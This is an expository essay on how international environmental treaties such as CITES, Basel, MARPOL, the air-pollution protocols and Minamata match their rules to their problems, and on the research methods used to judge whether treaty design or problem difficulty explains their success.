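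Officers often cannot tell one species from another, so the parties also list some species only because they resemble a threatened one. They have listed all of the roughly 28,000 orchid species as a group. In a briefing for the 2025 conference, the campaign group IFAW argued for listing two sloth species together because they are almost indistinguishable without genetic testing. In 2016 the parties listed every rosewood in the genus *Dalbergia* for similar reasons. Three years later they exempted finished musical instruments after orchestras and guitar makers complained. Listing look-alikes makes the rule enforceable, but it also requires permits for harmless trade.

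### Which species a trade rule can help

Pangolins, scaly mammals that people in Asia eat and use in medicine, meet the first condition well, because foreign demand is a main reason poachers take them. The Bornean orangutan does not meet it. The species has been on Appendix I since 1975, but loggers and palm oil growers have kept clearing its forest, and local people kill many of the animals. The palm oil is traded internationally, but CITES controls trade in orangutans, not palm oil.

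Challender and colleagues estimated how many species international trade threatens. They searched the assessments of 38,245 species classed as threatened or nearly so on the Red List, the standard inventory of extinction risk, and found signs of use or trade for 21,745. Software sorted some of these, and four trained people, who had agreed closely on a test batch, read the rest. They judged 2,211 species, or 5.8 per cent of the original 38,245, likely to be threatened by international trade. The share could be as high as 23 per cent if every species with too little information belonged in the group. Among species threatened by hunting, fishing, logging or collecting, they put the share threatened by international trade at about one in five, and use within countries accounts for the rest. Even a perfectly enforced CITES would therefore not address most overexploitation or most habitat loss.

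CITES lists 1,307 of the 2,211 species, or 59 per cent. These species are still in danger, but that does not show that listing fails. Parties list species because trade threatens them, and the Red List cannot show how they would have fared without listing.

Eyal Frank and David Wilcove studied 958 species that the Red List classed as threatened, at least partly by international trade, between 1994 and 2013. They compared the date of each Red List entry with the date of the species' CITES listing, if it had one. According to the University of Chicago's *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process*, which summarises their 2019 paper, 28 per cent had no CITES protection. For 62 per cent, protection either came up to 19 years late or had still not come after as long as 24 years. Even the most threatened species waited this long. Another 36 per cent were on the CITES lists before they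 reached the Red List. Delay may itself do damage, since traffickers can learn from the Red List that a species is rare while it still has no trade protection, according to Faunalytics' *Threatened Species Often Wait Years For Legal Protection*.

Frank and Wilcove wanted the parties to vote promptly on every such species. Scott, De Meulenaer and colleagues (2019), in *Criteria for CITES species protection*, objected to calling the 271 unlisted species a backlog. The Red List measures extinction risk, while CITES has separate criteria that include the importance of trade, so a species may not qualify if trade is only a minor threat. This is a fair objection to the size of the backlog, but it does not explain why species that did eventually qualify waited so long.

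Even when a species is listed promptly, there are far more people to police than under the ozone treaty, because anyone who can trap an animal or dig up a plant can supply the wildlife trade. Mitchell notes that this difference also influenced the roles states gave campaign groups and companies in monitoring the two treaties. Governments and donors spent at least 2.3 billion dollars on fighting wildlife trafficking between 2010 and 2018.

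### The ivory ban and the 2008 sale

The parties to CITES banned international trade in ivory in 1989, after a decade of heavy poaching. *International Ban on Ivory Sales and Its Effects on Elephant Poaching* (Lemieux and Clarke, 2009) compared elephant numbers in 37 African countries before the ban (1979 to 1989) and after it (1989 to 2007). The continent's total rose after the ban, but some countries kept losing elephants. Most of these losses occurred in or near countries with unregulated domestic ivory markets, which CITES left to national governments. Numbers fell by 31 per cent in the eleven countries that had civil wars and rose by 62 per cent in seventeen peaceful ones. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the ban caused the recovery, but the losses occurred where one would expect if poachers could still sell ivory near home.

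In 1997 the parties moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II, and they later moved South Africa's too. They allowed one-off sales of ivory from government stores, to Japan in 1999 and to Japan and China in 2008. Supporters of the sales expected legal ivory to take customers away from poachers. Critics feared that the sales would make it easier to pass off smuggled ivory as legal and make buying ivory respectable again.

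*Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) showed that theory alone cannot settle whether legal sales reduce illegal trade. Suppose that suppliers and buyers of illegal ivory respond equally strongly to its price, and that 100 tonnes of legal ivory go on sale. If nothing else changes, demand for illegal ivory falls by 100 tonnes at any given price, which lowers the price and reduces illegal sales by 50 tonnes. Now suppose that each legal tonne also attracts buyers for 0.6 tonnes of illegal ivory and, by making smuggling easier, leads smugglers to offer another 0.6 tonnes at any given price. Illegal sales then rise by 10 tonnes even though the price still falls, so a falling price does not show that a legal sale has reduced illegal trade.

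To find out what happened, they used data that CITES had begun collecting for this purpose. Rangers at 77 sites in Africa and Asia record every elephant carcass they find and whether poachers killed the animal. The measure is called PIKE:

PIKE = illegally killed carcasses ÷ all carcasses found

Dividing by all carcasses removes the effect of changes in elephant numbers or in how hard rangers search. Hsiang and Sekar compared each site with its own 2003–2013 average and found that this ratio jumped by about 66 per cent in 2008. Ivory smuggling out of Africa, estimated from seizures, rose by about 71 per cent. They found no such jump in natural elephant deaths or in China's purchases of other precious materials.

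In *A statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), CITES' own technical advisers rejected the finding, objecting mainly that the analysis gave a site with two carcasses the same weight as one with two hundred. Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?* (2016), reported that the jump disappeared when they weighted sites by number of carcasses, leaving a steady upward trend. They found the jump only at small sites, where a single judgement can change PIKE a lot. If a site has three carcasses and rangers reclassify one as poached, PIKE can go from one third to two thirds. Reclassifying just seven carcasses from 2008 made the jump statistically insignificant. They also found no marked change in ivory prices that year.

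According to the World Bank's *Weekly links September 30*, Hsiang and Sekar replied that coding and statistical errors had produced these results and that correcting them makes the jump appear at large sites too. In *Evidence should be used in global management of endangered species*, they answered the advisers' other explanations. Shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a jump in 2008, and the moratorium on further sales dated from 2007. Poaching of rhinos, tigers and leopards showed no matching jump, though those data were poorer.

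Both sides accept that poaching got worse. CITES reported a steady rise from 2006 to a peak in 2011, and savannah elephants declined by 30 per cent between 2007 and 2015, according to *State-space models reveal a continuing elephant poaching problem in most of Africa*. They disagree about whether the rise included a sudden jump and, if so, whether the sale caused it. The price evidence gives the sceptics little support, for the reason already given. But the legal ivory reached China only in the spring of 2009, so a jump in 2008 would have to come from dealers and poachers reacting to the July announcement. CITES never released the monthly figures that could test this. There was also only one world ivory market, so there is no other market to compare it with. The 66 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the sale did.

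The use of legal ivory to disguise smuggled ivory is better documented. China issued a photo identity card with each legal carving above trinket size. Hsiang and Sekar quote a 2012 report that dealers kept the cards when they sold the carvings and reused them for smuggled pieces that looked similar. Officers could check a card but could not match it to a particular carving. At the 2025 CITES conference, the parties rejected a proposal from Namibia to sell its registered raw ivory.

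### The Basel Convention

Hazardous waste raised a different problem, because the people at risk live in the country that receives it. In 1988 Nigerians discovered that an Italian businessman had stored thousands of drums of toxic waste in the port of Koko. Governments adopted the Basel Convention the next year, and almost every state has joined it, though the United States has signed but not ratified it.

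The convention's main instrument is prior informed consent. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting country must tell the importing country and any country on the route, in writing, what the waste is and where it is going. The importing country can agree, set conditions, refuse or ask for more information. The exporting country may not allow the shipment until it has written consent and proof of a contract for sound disposal. A document travels with the shipment, and the disposal firm reports when the waste arrives and when it has disposed of it. If the shipment cannot be completed as agreed, the exporting country must normally take the waste back. Parties may not trade in controlled waste with non-parties without a separate agreement of equal standard. Since 2019 a further amendment has barred richer countries that accept it from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones.

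The consent requirement suits dumping abroad, because the waste has to cross a border. It does nothing about waste that a factory dumps at home. Waste is also harder to recognise than a tusk, because whether something is waste depends partly on what its owner intends to do with it. A container of old computers may be second-hand goods or scrap, and exporters have often labelled scrap as goods for reuse. In 2022 the parties adopted amendments, effective from January 2025, that extended the requirement to all electronic waste. Consent therefore no longer depends on whether a broken computer is hazardous, though there can still be disputes over whether it is waste.

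### The plastic-waste amendments

Before 2021 most plastic scrap moved freely under the Basel Convention because it did not count as hazardous. In 2019 the parties adopted amendments, effective 1 January 2021, that require consent for all plastic waste except clean, sorted, non-hazardous plastic bound for recycling. Mixed or dirty household packaging, for example, now needs consent even though it is not hazardous.

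Inspectors have to open the container and decide whether a bale is "almost free from contamination", a phrase that the amendments do not define with a number. The customs code for plastic waste was no help when the rules began, because it sorted waste by polymer and not by cleanliness.

World trade in plastic waste had already fallen by about half when the amendments took effect, because China, the largest buyer, stopped accepting most of it in 2018. Japan's exports show how hard it is to separate the effect of the amendments from that of China's decision. They fell from about 1.4 million tonnes in 2017 to about 0.8 million in 2020 and a little over 0.6 million in 2021. The 2021 drop of roughly a quarter was steeper than the drop in either of the two previous years. This is consistent with an effect of the amendments, but sea freight also became much more expensive that year.

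Some of the trade continued where the rules were weaker. The European Union banned exports of mixed and dirty plastic waste to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Türkiye, an OECD member, remained a leading destination, and in 2021 campaigners found European packaging dumped and burnt near Adana. A 2024 EU law bans all plastic-waste exports to non-OECD countries from November 2026. American exporters kept shipping plastic waste to Malaysia, which stopped accepting it from countries outside the Basel Convention in July 2025.

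### The dispute over limiting plastic production

Only about 2 per cent of the world's plastic waste crosses a border. If an importing country refuses a shipment, the exporter must dispose of it elsewhere, usually in a landfill or incinerator at home. The manufacturer has already sold the plastic and loses nothing. More expensive disposal could in theory reduce demand for new plastic, but only if manufacturers bore the cost, which the Basel Convention does not require. The OECD estimates that annual global plastic use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, to 460 million tonnes, and that only about 9 per cent of plastic waste was recycled.

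In 2022 the United Nations Environment Assembly therefore opened talks on a separate treaty to end plastic pollution, covering the "full life cycle" of plastic. Governments disagree about whether that phrase includes a limit on production. At Busan in late 2024 more than a hundred countries supported a proposal for a global target to reduce production. They argue that waste collection cannot keep up with growing output, that new plastic is often too cheap for recycled plastic to compete with, and that making it from oil and gas emits a lot of greenhouse gas. A cap would also apply to polymer plants, which are far fewer than the places where people throw plastic away.

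Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and other oil and gas producers oppose a cap on total polymer, and the United States joined them in 2025. They have an obvious commercial interest, but some of their arguments concern fit. A cap would treat plastic in a water pipe, which does not reach the sea, the same as a sachet in a town without rubbish collection, which often does. Substitutes such as glass and aluminium can take more energy to make and move. Opponents also say that poorer countries will need more plastic as they grow. They therefore want the treaty to concentrate on waste collection, product design and recycling.

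How well a cap on plastic production fits depends on which harm the treaty is meant to reduce. A cap would act directly on the greenhouse gases from making plastic. It would be an imprecise way to reduce litter, just as limiting fertiliser production would be for runoff, though a ban on particular throwaway products could be more precise. CFC makers could sell replacements for nearly everything they gave up, but polymer makers have no comparable product to turn to.

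The talks in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty. Supporters of a production cap rejected the chair's draft, which had dropped the article on production. Delegates returned to Geneva for a day in February 2026 to elect a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, but the question of production remained open. The negotiators have never settled whether they may vote when consensus fails, so a small group of producing countries can block a cap that most governments want.

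## Equipment rules and limits on point sources of pollution

Nobody sells the oil that a ship pumps overboard or the sulphur that leaves a chimney, so trade permits and production accounts do not cover them. A rule can instead apply to the release itself, or to the equipment that causes or prevents it. Governments tried both on oil tankers, which makes tankers one of the best cases for comparing the two approaches.

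### Two rules for the same tankers

An empty tanker needs weight to sail safely. Until the 1950s, crews who had delivered their oil filled some cargo tanks with sea water as ballast and washed out the others. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average ship, clings to the tank walls and mixes with this water. Crews pumped the mixture into the sea before they reached the next loading port, because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. According to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

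MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, revised in 1978, limits what a tanker may discharge. Within 50 miles of land and in specially protected areas, the discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit is 60 litres of oil per mile. At that rate, a tanker could discharge all 400 tons of its leftover oil in nearly 8,000 miles, less than the distance from Rotterdam to the Persian Gulf around the Cape of Good Hope. The strictest limit is therefore on the total for each voyage, which is one fifteen-thousandth of the ship's cargo capacity, or less than 7 tons for a ship that carries 100,000 tons. To meet it, the crew lets the oil separate from the washing water, keeps the oil on board and loads the next cargo on top of it.

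If every crew had obeyed the discharge limits, almost all of the pollution would have ended. But a patrol aircraft that spotted a slick had to link it to a ship, and only the courts of the state where the ship was registered could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit. The limit on total discharge was easier to check, because a tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its residue. However, the inspectors who could see this worked in oil-exporting ports, and their governments had little reason to inconvenience the customers who bought their oil.

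MARPOL also requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so it never touches oil. Crude-oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of oil instead of sea water, and the residue goes ashore with the rest of the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 must have one or the other, those built between 1980 and 1982 must have segregated tanks, and newer ones must have both. The rules start at 20,000 tonnes of carrying capacity, according to the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003).

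Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules. Segregated tanks cost about $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling under the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The shipping states accepted the rules largely because the United States was pressing for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

### Why owners obeyed one rule and crews broke the other

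*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) found far higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. By 1991, more than nine in ten large tankers in each age group had the required equipment. Evidence on discharges is thinner, but oil companies' surveys of arriving tankers in the 1970s found average discharges several times the legal total.

A captain can break a discharge limit without anyone's help, and the evidence disperses. An owner who wants a tanker without segregated tanks needs a shipyard to build it, a classification society (a private body that certifies how ships are built) to approve it and an insurer to cover it. These firms gain nothing from the breach and risk their reputations. They were few and already checked ships for safety, so governments did not have to create a new inspection service. Every tanker of 150 gross tons or more must also pass a survey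 and obtain a pollution certificate before it enters service, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Inspectors in any port can check the certificate and the fittings, and they can detain the ship if equipment is missing, which immediately costs the owner money. Mitchell concludes that the equipment rules prevented violations, while the discharge limits could only deter them.

Both rules applied to the same countries in the same years, and owners had strong financial reasons to break both. Differences in wealth or public opinion between countries therefore cannot explain the gap in compliance. Cost does not explain it in any simple way either, because owners obeyed the more expensive rule. The 17,000 dollars saved by careful handling went to the owner of the oil, not to independent tanker owners, who carried oil for others. Crude-oil washing also recovers oil that can be sold,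 so some owners might have installed it without a treaty once oil prices rose in the 1970s. Segregated tanks are stronger evidence that the rule had an effect, because they earned the owner nothing.

The comparison does not hold timing and political backing constant. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem, had much more power to influence other states and could learn from over fifteen years of failed policy. The U.S. Coast Guard applied the equipment rules to foreign tankers entering American waters from June 1981, two years before MARPOL came into force. Part of the success may therefore be due to American pressure. But the type of rule also determined what that pressure could achieve, because the United States could turn away a ship that lacked segregated tanks but could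 not prosecute a foreign ship for a discharge in mid-ocean. Mitchell (1994) argues that the rules succeeded by exploiting such differences in what states wanted and were able to do.

The equipment does not prevent all oil pollution. Crude-oil washing helps only if the crew does it properly, and neither device deals with oily water from the engine room. Still, the rules on shipbuilding worked better than the discharge limits, even though the limits acted directly on the pollution. A rule's closeness to the harm is therefore a poor guide to whether it fits. It mattered more that shipbuilding involved a few firms, which did their work before the ship sailed and had little to gain from cheating.

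### Sulphur, nitrogen oxides and ammonia

European and North American states signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, when acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. They have since added protocols on particular pollutants. Europe has made smaller cuts in pollutants that come from more scattered sources.

Sulphur dioxide came mainly from coal and oil burned in power stations and factories. Because the sulphur is in the fuel, officials can estimate emissions from fuel records. An operator can buy low-sulphur coal, switch to gas or install a scrubber, which washes the sulphur out of the exhaust. One such change at a large power station can cut emissions by tens of thousands of tonnes a year. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required each party to cut its emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The Oslo Protocol of 1994 replaced this flat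 rate with national targets, based partly on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb, and added emission limits for large new plants.

Nitrogen oxides are harder to control. Most of them form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine, so cleaner fuel does little to reduce them. Vehicles are also a major source. In the Sofia Protocol of 1988, states agreed to return to their 1987 emissions by the end of 1994 and to set standards for new vehicles and large new plants. They also agreed to supply unleaded petrol, because lead ruins catalytic converters. Regulators can apply vehicle standards to a few manufacturers instead of hundreds of millions of vehicles, because a new model needs approval before sale, much as a tanker needs a certificate before it sails.

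Ammonia from manure and fertiliser evaporates from animal sheds, slurry stores and fields, and contributes to fine-particle pollution and the over-fertilising of heaths and bogs. States first limited it in the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which also covers sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Under the protocol, governments are expected to write a code of good farming practice. The protocol also encourages covers on slurry stores at large pig and poultry farms and manure-spreading methods that lose less ammonia, but governments have considerable freedom to decide which measures suit their farms.

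The parties amended the Gothenburg Protocol in 2012 to set percentage cuts from 2005 levels, to be met by 2020 and maintained afterwards. The European Environment Agency's *European Union emission inventory report 1990‑2024* (2026) gives the EU's results:

| Pollutant | Largest EU source | Cut required by 2020 | Cut achieved by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur oxides | Energy production | 59% | 86% |
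| Nitrogen oxides | Road transport | 40% | 54% |
| Ammonia | Agriculture (94%) | 6% | 18% |

The order is the same in Britain, where sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 85 per cent between 2005 and 2022, nitrogen oxides by 63 per cent and ammonia by 12 per cent, according to *Emissions of air pollutants in the UK*.

The EU beat all three targets. It beat the one for ammonia because that target required so little, which illustrates Mitchell and colleagues' warning that high compliance need not mean high effectiveness. The number of countries on course for their stricter 2030 targets is misleading for the same reason. In 2024, 13 EU members had already met their 2030 target for ammonia and only 10 had met theirs for nitrogen oxides, according to the European Environment Agency's *Air pollution in Europe 2026 reporting status under the NEC Directive* (2026). By that measure ammonia looks like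 the easier problem, although its emissions have fallen by only a third as much in percentage terms.

The trends also do not show how much the treaty achieved. EU law contains the same 2020 commitments, and Air Quality News' *European air quality improving but unequal burden and farm pollution persists* attributes most of the improvement to vehicle standards, cleaner fuels, industrial upgrades and the move away from coal. Some of the improvement would have happened without the treaty, and some statistical studies find that the first sulphur protocol had no separate effect.

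Since 2015, nitrogen oxide emissions have fallen by 39 per cent in EU industry and by 40 per cent in road transport, according to Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, as quoted by Human Progress. Vehicle standards therefore worked about as well as factory standards over that period, even though vehicles are scattered sources. But vehicle standards are harder to check than tanker standards, because an inspector can see a ballast tank but cannot see whether a car's exhaust treatment works on the road. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. Other makers' diesels also emitted far more on the road than in tests. The Gothenburg Protocol allows a country to adjust its figures if the accepted estimate of what a source emits has changed since the country took on its target, and several countries have done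 so for diesel cars.

Governments can regulate car emissions at the factory, but farms have no equivalent point of control. Ammonia emissions from a field, like those of nitrous oxide, depend on the weather and on how the farmer spreads the manure, so an inspector would have to be there when it is spread. But some ammonia emissions depend on buildings and machinery, which governments can regulate. The Netherlands has required farmers since the 1990s to put slurry into the soil instead of spraying it on top, and its ammonia emissions have fallen by more than half since 1990. It is also one of six EU members that had met all their 2030 targets by 2024. The small cuts elsewhere may therefore reflect governments' reluctance to impose costs on farmers as well as the difficulty of controlling emissions from fields.

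### Mercury

The Minamata Convention applies several instruments to one substance, mercury. It is named after a Japanese city where a chemical company's waste poisoned thousands of people who ate fish from the bay. Governments adopted it in 2013, it came into force in 2017, and it had 153 parties in late 2025. Mercury damages the brain and nerves, especially before birth, and it never breaks down because it is an element.

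Scientists nominated by the parties estimate that world emissions of mercury to the air were higher in 2022, at about 1,860 tonnes, than in 2010, but had fallen from a peak of 1,980 tonnes in 2018. These figures are from a draft of the Minamata Convention's *Executive summary of the OESG Scientific Report* (2026), and a later draft from April gives the same figures.

The largest fall was in chlor-alkali plants, which make chlorine and caustic soda from salt water, some of them with mercury electrodes. The convention bans this use of mercury from 2025. Emissions from these plants fell by 95 per cent between 1970 and 2022 and by 49 per cent between 2010 and 2022, so they had already fallen by about 90 per cent by 2010, before the treaty existed. The ban required the remaining users to make a change that most of the industry had already made. Mexico missed the deadline, and the convention's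 compliance committee has recommended that it finish by 2028.

The rule for vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, has achieved less. Plants in China make it from coal with a mercury catalyst. The ban on this use begins five years after the parties agree that mercury-free catalysts are technically and economically feasible. At their meeting in November 2025, the EU, Norway and the United States proposed to declare them feasible. China disputed the evidence, and without consensus the parties postponed the question to 2027, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The condition was meant to prevent a ban before there was a workable substitute, but in practice it allows the main user to delay the ban.

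The convention sets a date for each product it covers, after which no party may make, import or export it. The date was 2020 or 2025 for most batteries, thermometers and skin-lightening creams, and is 2027 for the last fluorescent lamps. In 2025 the parties added dental amalgam, the silver-coloured filling. All but two of the negotiating parties wanted to phase it out by 2030, but they settled on 2034, with an exception where the dentist considers it necessary for the patient. Creams with mercury are still on sale in many countries despite the ban, and the parties have asked Interpol and the World Customs Organization to help trace them.

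Mercury emissions linked to products and to manufacturing other than chlor-alkali appear to have risen moderately by 2022, when many of the bans had not yet taken effect. Even once in force, the bans will not remove mercury from lamps and thermometers already in use. That mercury can escape when people break, bury or burn them, as CFCs leak from old refrigerators.

Power stations, smelters, waste incinerators and cement works release mercury because it is present in their coal or ore. The convention requires new plants to use the best available technology within five years of a country joining. For existing plants, governments have ten years to act and can choose from several measures, including emission limits. Emissions from these sources fell by only 2 per cent between 2010 and 2022, because rises of 18 per cent from metals and 26 per cent from cement almost cancelled out a 21 per cent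 fall from burning coal. Such standards make each plant cleaner but do not cap total emissions, so growth in output can offset the gains. These figures are not yet a fair test of the standards, though, because the first parties have until 2027 to act on existing plants.

Small-scale gold mining is the largest source of mercury emissions and has the weakest rule. Miners mix mercury into crushed ore, where it binds to the gold, and then heat the lump until the mercury evaporates. More than ten million people mine this way, many of them poor and unlicensed. The convention does not ban the practice, but countries where it is significant must write a national plan to reduce mercury use and stop the worst methods, such as heating the lump in the open or near homes. Estimated emissions from this mining rose by 49 per cent between 2010 and 2022 and now account for half of the world total, and scientists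 believe countries under-report them.

Controlling the supply of mercury means regulating fewer people. The convention bans new mercury mines, gives existing ones fifteen years to close and requires an importing country's written consent for each trade. But gold mining remains an allowed use, so much of the trade that feeds it is legal. In its *Quick Views on the Minamata Convention on Mercury*, the campaign network IPEN calls for ending the legal trade in mercury and its allowed use in gold mining by 2032. Smuggling could still undermine a ban. Parties have reported illegal mercury mines on their territory and smuggling, particularly to gold miners (Minamata Convention, 2025). In 2025 the parties commissioned a study of illegal supply and asked governments to submit overdue national plans, but they did not further restrict mercury for gold mining. A ban would also work better if miners could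 afford other ways of extracting gold, which the national plans are supposed to help with.

The parties will consider their first formal evaluation of the convention in Geneva in June 2027. Air measurements are of limited help so far. About half of the 77 monitoring sites with at least five years of data show falling mercury, and almost all the others show no trend, but most of the sites are in the northern hemisphere, far from the main gold-mining regions. Samplers in West and Central Africa found average concentrations about ten times the world average, but they have not run long enough to show whether levels are rising.

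## Telling a well-matched instrument from an easy problem

Some rules that look well matched to their problems may have succeeded because the problems were easy. Most of the chlor-alkali industry had given up mercury before the Minamata Convention banned its use there, and the makers of CFCs had replacements to sell. States may tend to write clear, enforceable rules for problems that are already easy to solve. If so, an easy problem explains both the good match and the good result, and copying the rule to a harder problem would achieve little.

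### Why an easy problem can pass for a good design

Mitchell gives four reasons why nobody can compare treaties fairly without also comparing the problems they address. One is that problem structure is a rival explanation for a treaty's success, since a treaty may do well because its design is good or because its problem is easy. Another is that problem structure affects how much a given design can do. For example, treaties without sanctions may work when states have to change little and fail when they have to change a lot.

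Success also means different things for different problems. Under the ozone treaty, it means use of the gases falls and stays down. Fisheries treaties usually aim for larger long-run catches, so catches should first drop while the stock recovers, then rise above the level that continued overfishing would have allowed. A researcher who looked only for permanently lower catches would record a recovered fishery as a failure.

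The remaining reason, endogeneity, causes the most trouble. A problem's features influence both which treaty states write and how states behave once it exists. Suppose that states always limited production where a few firms make a harmful good, and always used trade permits where millions of people supply it. Comparing production limits with permits would then also mean comparing problems with few suppliers to problems with millions. Looking only at problems with few suppliers would leave nothing to compare, because all of them would have production limits. Mitchell calls this extreme perfect endogeneity. Knowing the problem would be enough to predict both the rule and the outcome, and the rule would have no effect of its own. Some realists, who explain world politics by the power and interests of states, hold roughly this view of international institutions.

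Mitchell doubts that endogeneity is ever perfect, because negotiators would then have no choice. He expects states with similar problems to have a limited but real choice of rules, and he proposes comparing treaties on problems that are as alike as possible. His example is tuna on the high seas, where states had negotiated eight multilateral agreements, two of which never entered into force. Similar fleets supply one world market, so the temptation to overfish is similar everywhere. The fishing states are able to stop, and no state can legally keep the others out. Yet states have tried different rules, including quotas, minimum fish sizes, closed seasons or areas, and limits on fishing effort, some binding and some not. A researcher would still have to check for remaining differences, such as the number of fleets, the price of each species and how well scientists know each stock.

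Comparing the tuna agreements cannot show the effect of a feature they all share. If every one of them has a scientific committee, the problem probably forced states to create one, and a researcher can only compare different kinds of committee. Mitchell's article proposes this study but does not carry it out. The more alike the problems are, the less a researcher can learn about whether a rule would work on a different problem, which is what anyone who wants to borrow the rule needs to know. Tuna partly makes up for this because it is a hard case, so there is some reason to expect a rule that works there to work on easier problems. Comparing two rules for the same oil tankers applies the same logic within a single treaty.

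### Rules that ask for little

In the early 1990s several scholars saw good news in the evidence on compliance and concluded that treaties need little enforcement. They found that states mostly kept their treaties and seldom faced punishment. When states broke a rule, it was usually because the text was unclear, they lacked the means to comply, or circumstances had changed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call these scholars the managerial school, and accept their finding but reject their conclusion.

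Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend much effort negotiating one they expect everybody to break. Downs and colleagues therefore want to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

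Their model of a tariff agreement shows why depth matters. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The only penalty is that the other country goes back to high tariffs for a time. If both discount the future at 5 per cent a period, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. High compliance without punishment may therefore mean only that the treaty required little.

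The same applies to fit. A rule that everyone obeys may act at the right point, or it may require almost nothing, as the EU's first ammonia target did. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, quotes Downs and colleagues' example of the plan for protecting the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus on the plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

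Mitchell and colleagues reply that states work hard to negotiate treaties because they want the treaties to change behaviour. This is a weak argument by itself, since governments also negotiate to be seen doing something. Their better argument is that researchers have documented many cases in which states did less damage than they would have without the treaty.

Bernauer and colleagues used more than 200 global environmental treaties to test the related idea that states avoid demanding ones. Treaties with specific obligations had fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference, while financial or technical help and procedures for settling disputes attracted members. This suggests that negotiators can add enforcement without driving states away. But states can ratify a treaty without changing their behaviour, and the sample contains only treaties that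 governments concluded. Bernauer and colleagues concede that some of the hardest problems may never reach negotiation or produce a treaty. Any study of existing regimes leaves those problems out, so it probably underestimates how much difficulty matters.

### What two databases of regimes show

Two groups of researchers have tried to separate the effects of the problem from those of the regime's design by comparing many regimes at once. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares their results.

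Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and their colleagues published the findings of the Oslo-Seattle Project in 2002. They wrote case studies of fourteen regimes, including those on nuclear non-proliferation and satellite communication, and split the regimes into components and phases, which gave 44 cases, 37 of them usable. They scored each case on 33 variables, including how malign the problem was on a scale of one to four. A problem is malign when states' interests conflict, for example because states gain by cheating or because some bear the burdens while others get the benefits. It is benign when their interests mostly coincide.

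A second group built the International Regimes Database by collecting answers to more than 200 questions about 23 environmental regimes, which they divided into 92 elements. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, coded most elements separately, which produced 172 codings.

The table shows how strongly some of the features correlated with good results. A figure of 1 would be a perfect correlation, 0 would be no correlation, and a negative figure would mean the feature went with worse results. Each figure is the average of several calculations, each holding one other feature constant.

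| Feature | Oslo-Seattle: behaviour changed | Oslo-Seattle: problem solved | Regimes Database: states complied | Regimes Database: problem improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem poorly understood | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Problem malign | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Power favours states that want action | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Rules deep and dense (demanding and extensive) | not compared | not compared | 0.40 | 0.33 |

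Difficulty clearly matters, but malignity matters less than one might expect. In the Oslo-Seattle data, its effect is too small to distinguish from zero, and it does serious harm mainly when scientists also understand the problem poorly. Powerful supporters help most when interests conflict. In the Regimes Database, the correlation between supporters' power and compliance is 0.53 where interests conflict most and −0.14 where interests largely align. Mitchell described this kind of dependence on the problem.

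In the most quoted result from the Oslo-Seattle Project, a regime with high capacity (strong institutions, skilled leadership and a favourable balance of power) has odds of nineteen to one (95 per cent) of substantially improving behaviour when the problem is well understood and fairly benign. A regime with low capacity facing a malign and poorly understood problem has odds of one to eight (11 per cent). Both the problem and the regime's capacity differ between the two cases, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

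*Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) concludes that design often matters more than whether a problem is benign or malign. It contrasts the poor protection of Atlantic tuna by generally friendly states with the successful Antarctic regime, which rivals created during the Cold War. But friendly governments can still have fleets that gain by overfishing, and nobody was mining Antarctica when the Antarctic Treaty was signed in 1959. The examples show that good relations between states are a poor measure of how easy a problem is, but they are weaker evidence that design made the difference.

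The depth and density of the rules provide better evidence that design matters. Breitmeier and colleagues first modelled compliance in the Regimes Database using the problem, the balance of power and the voting rule. This model scored 0.28 on a measure of statistical fit that runs from 0 to 1, and adding the depth and density of the rules raised the score to 0.54. For improvement in the problem itself, the same addition raised the score only from 0.05 to 0.18. States also complied more where the rules were more demanding, which counts against a simple version of the argument about shallow treaties.

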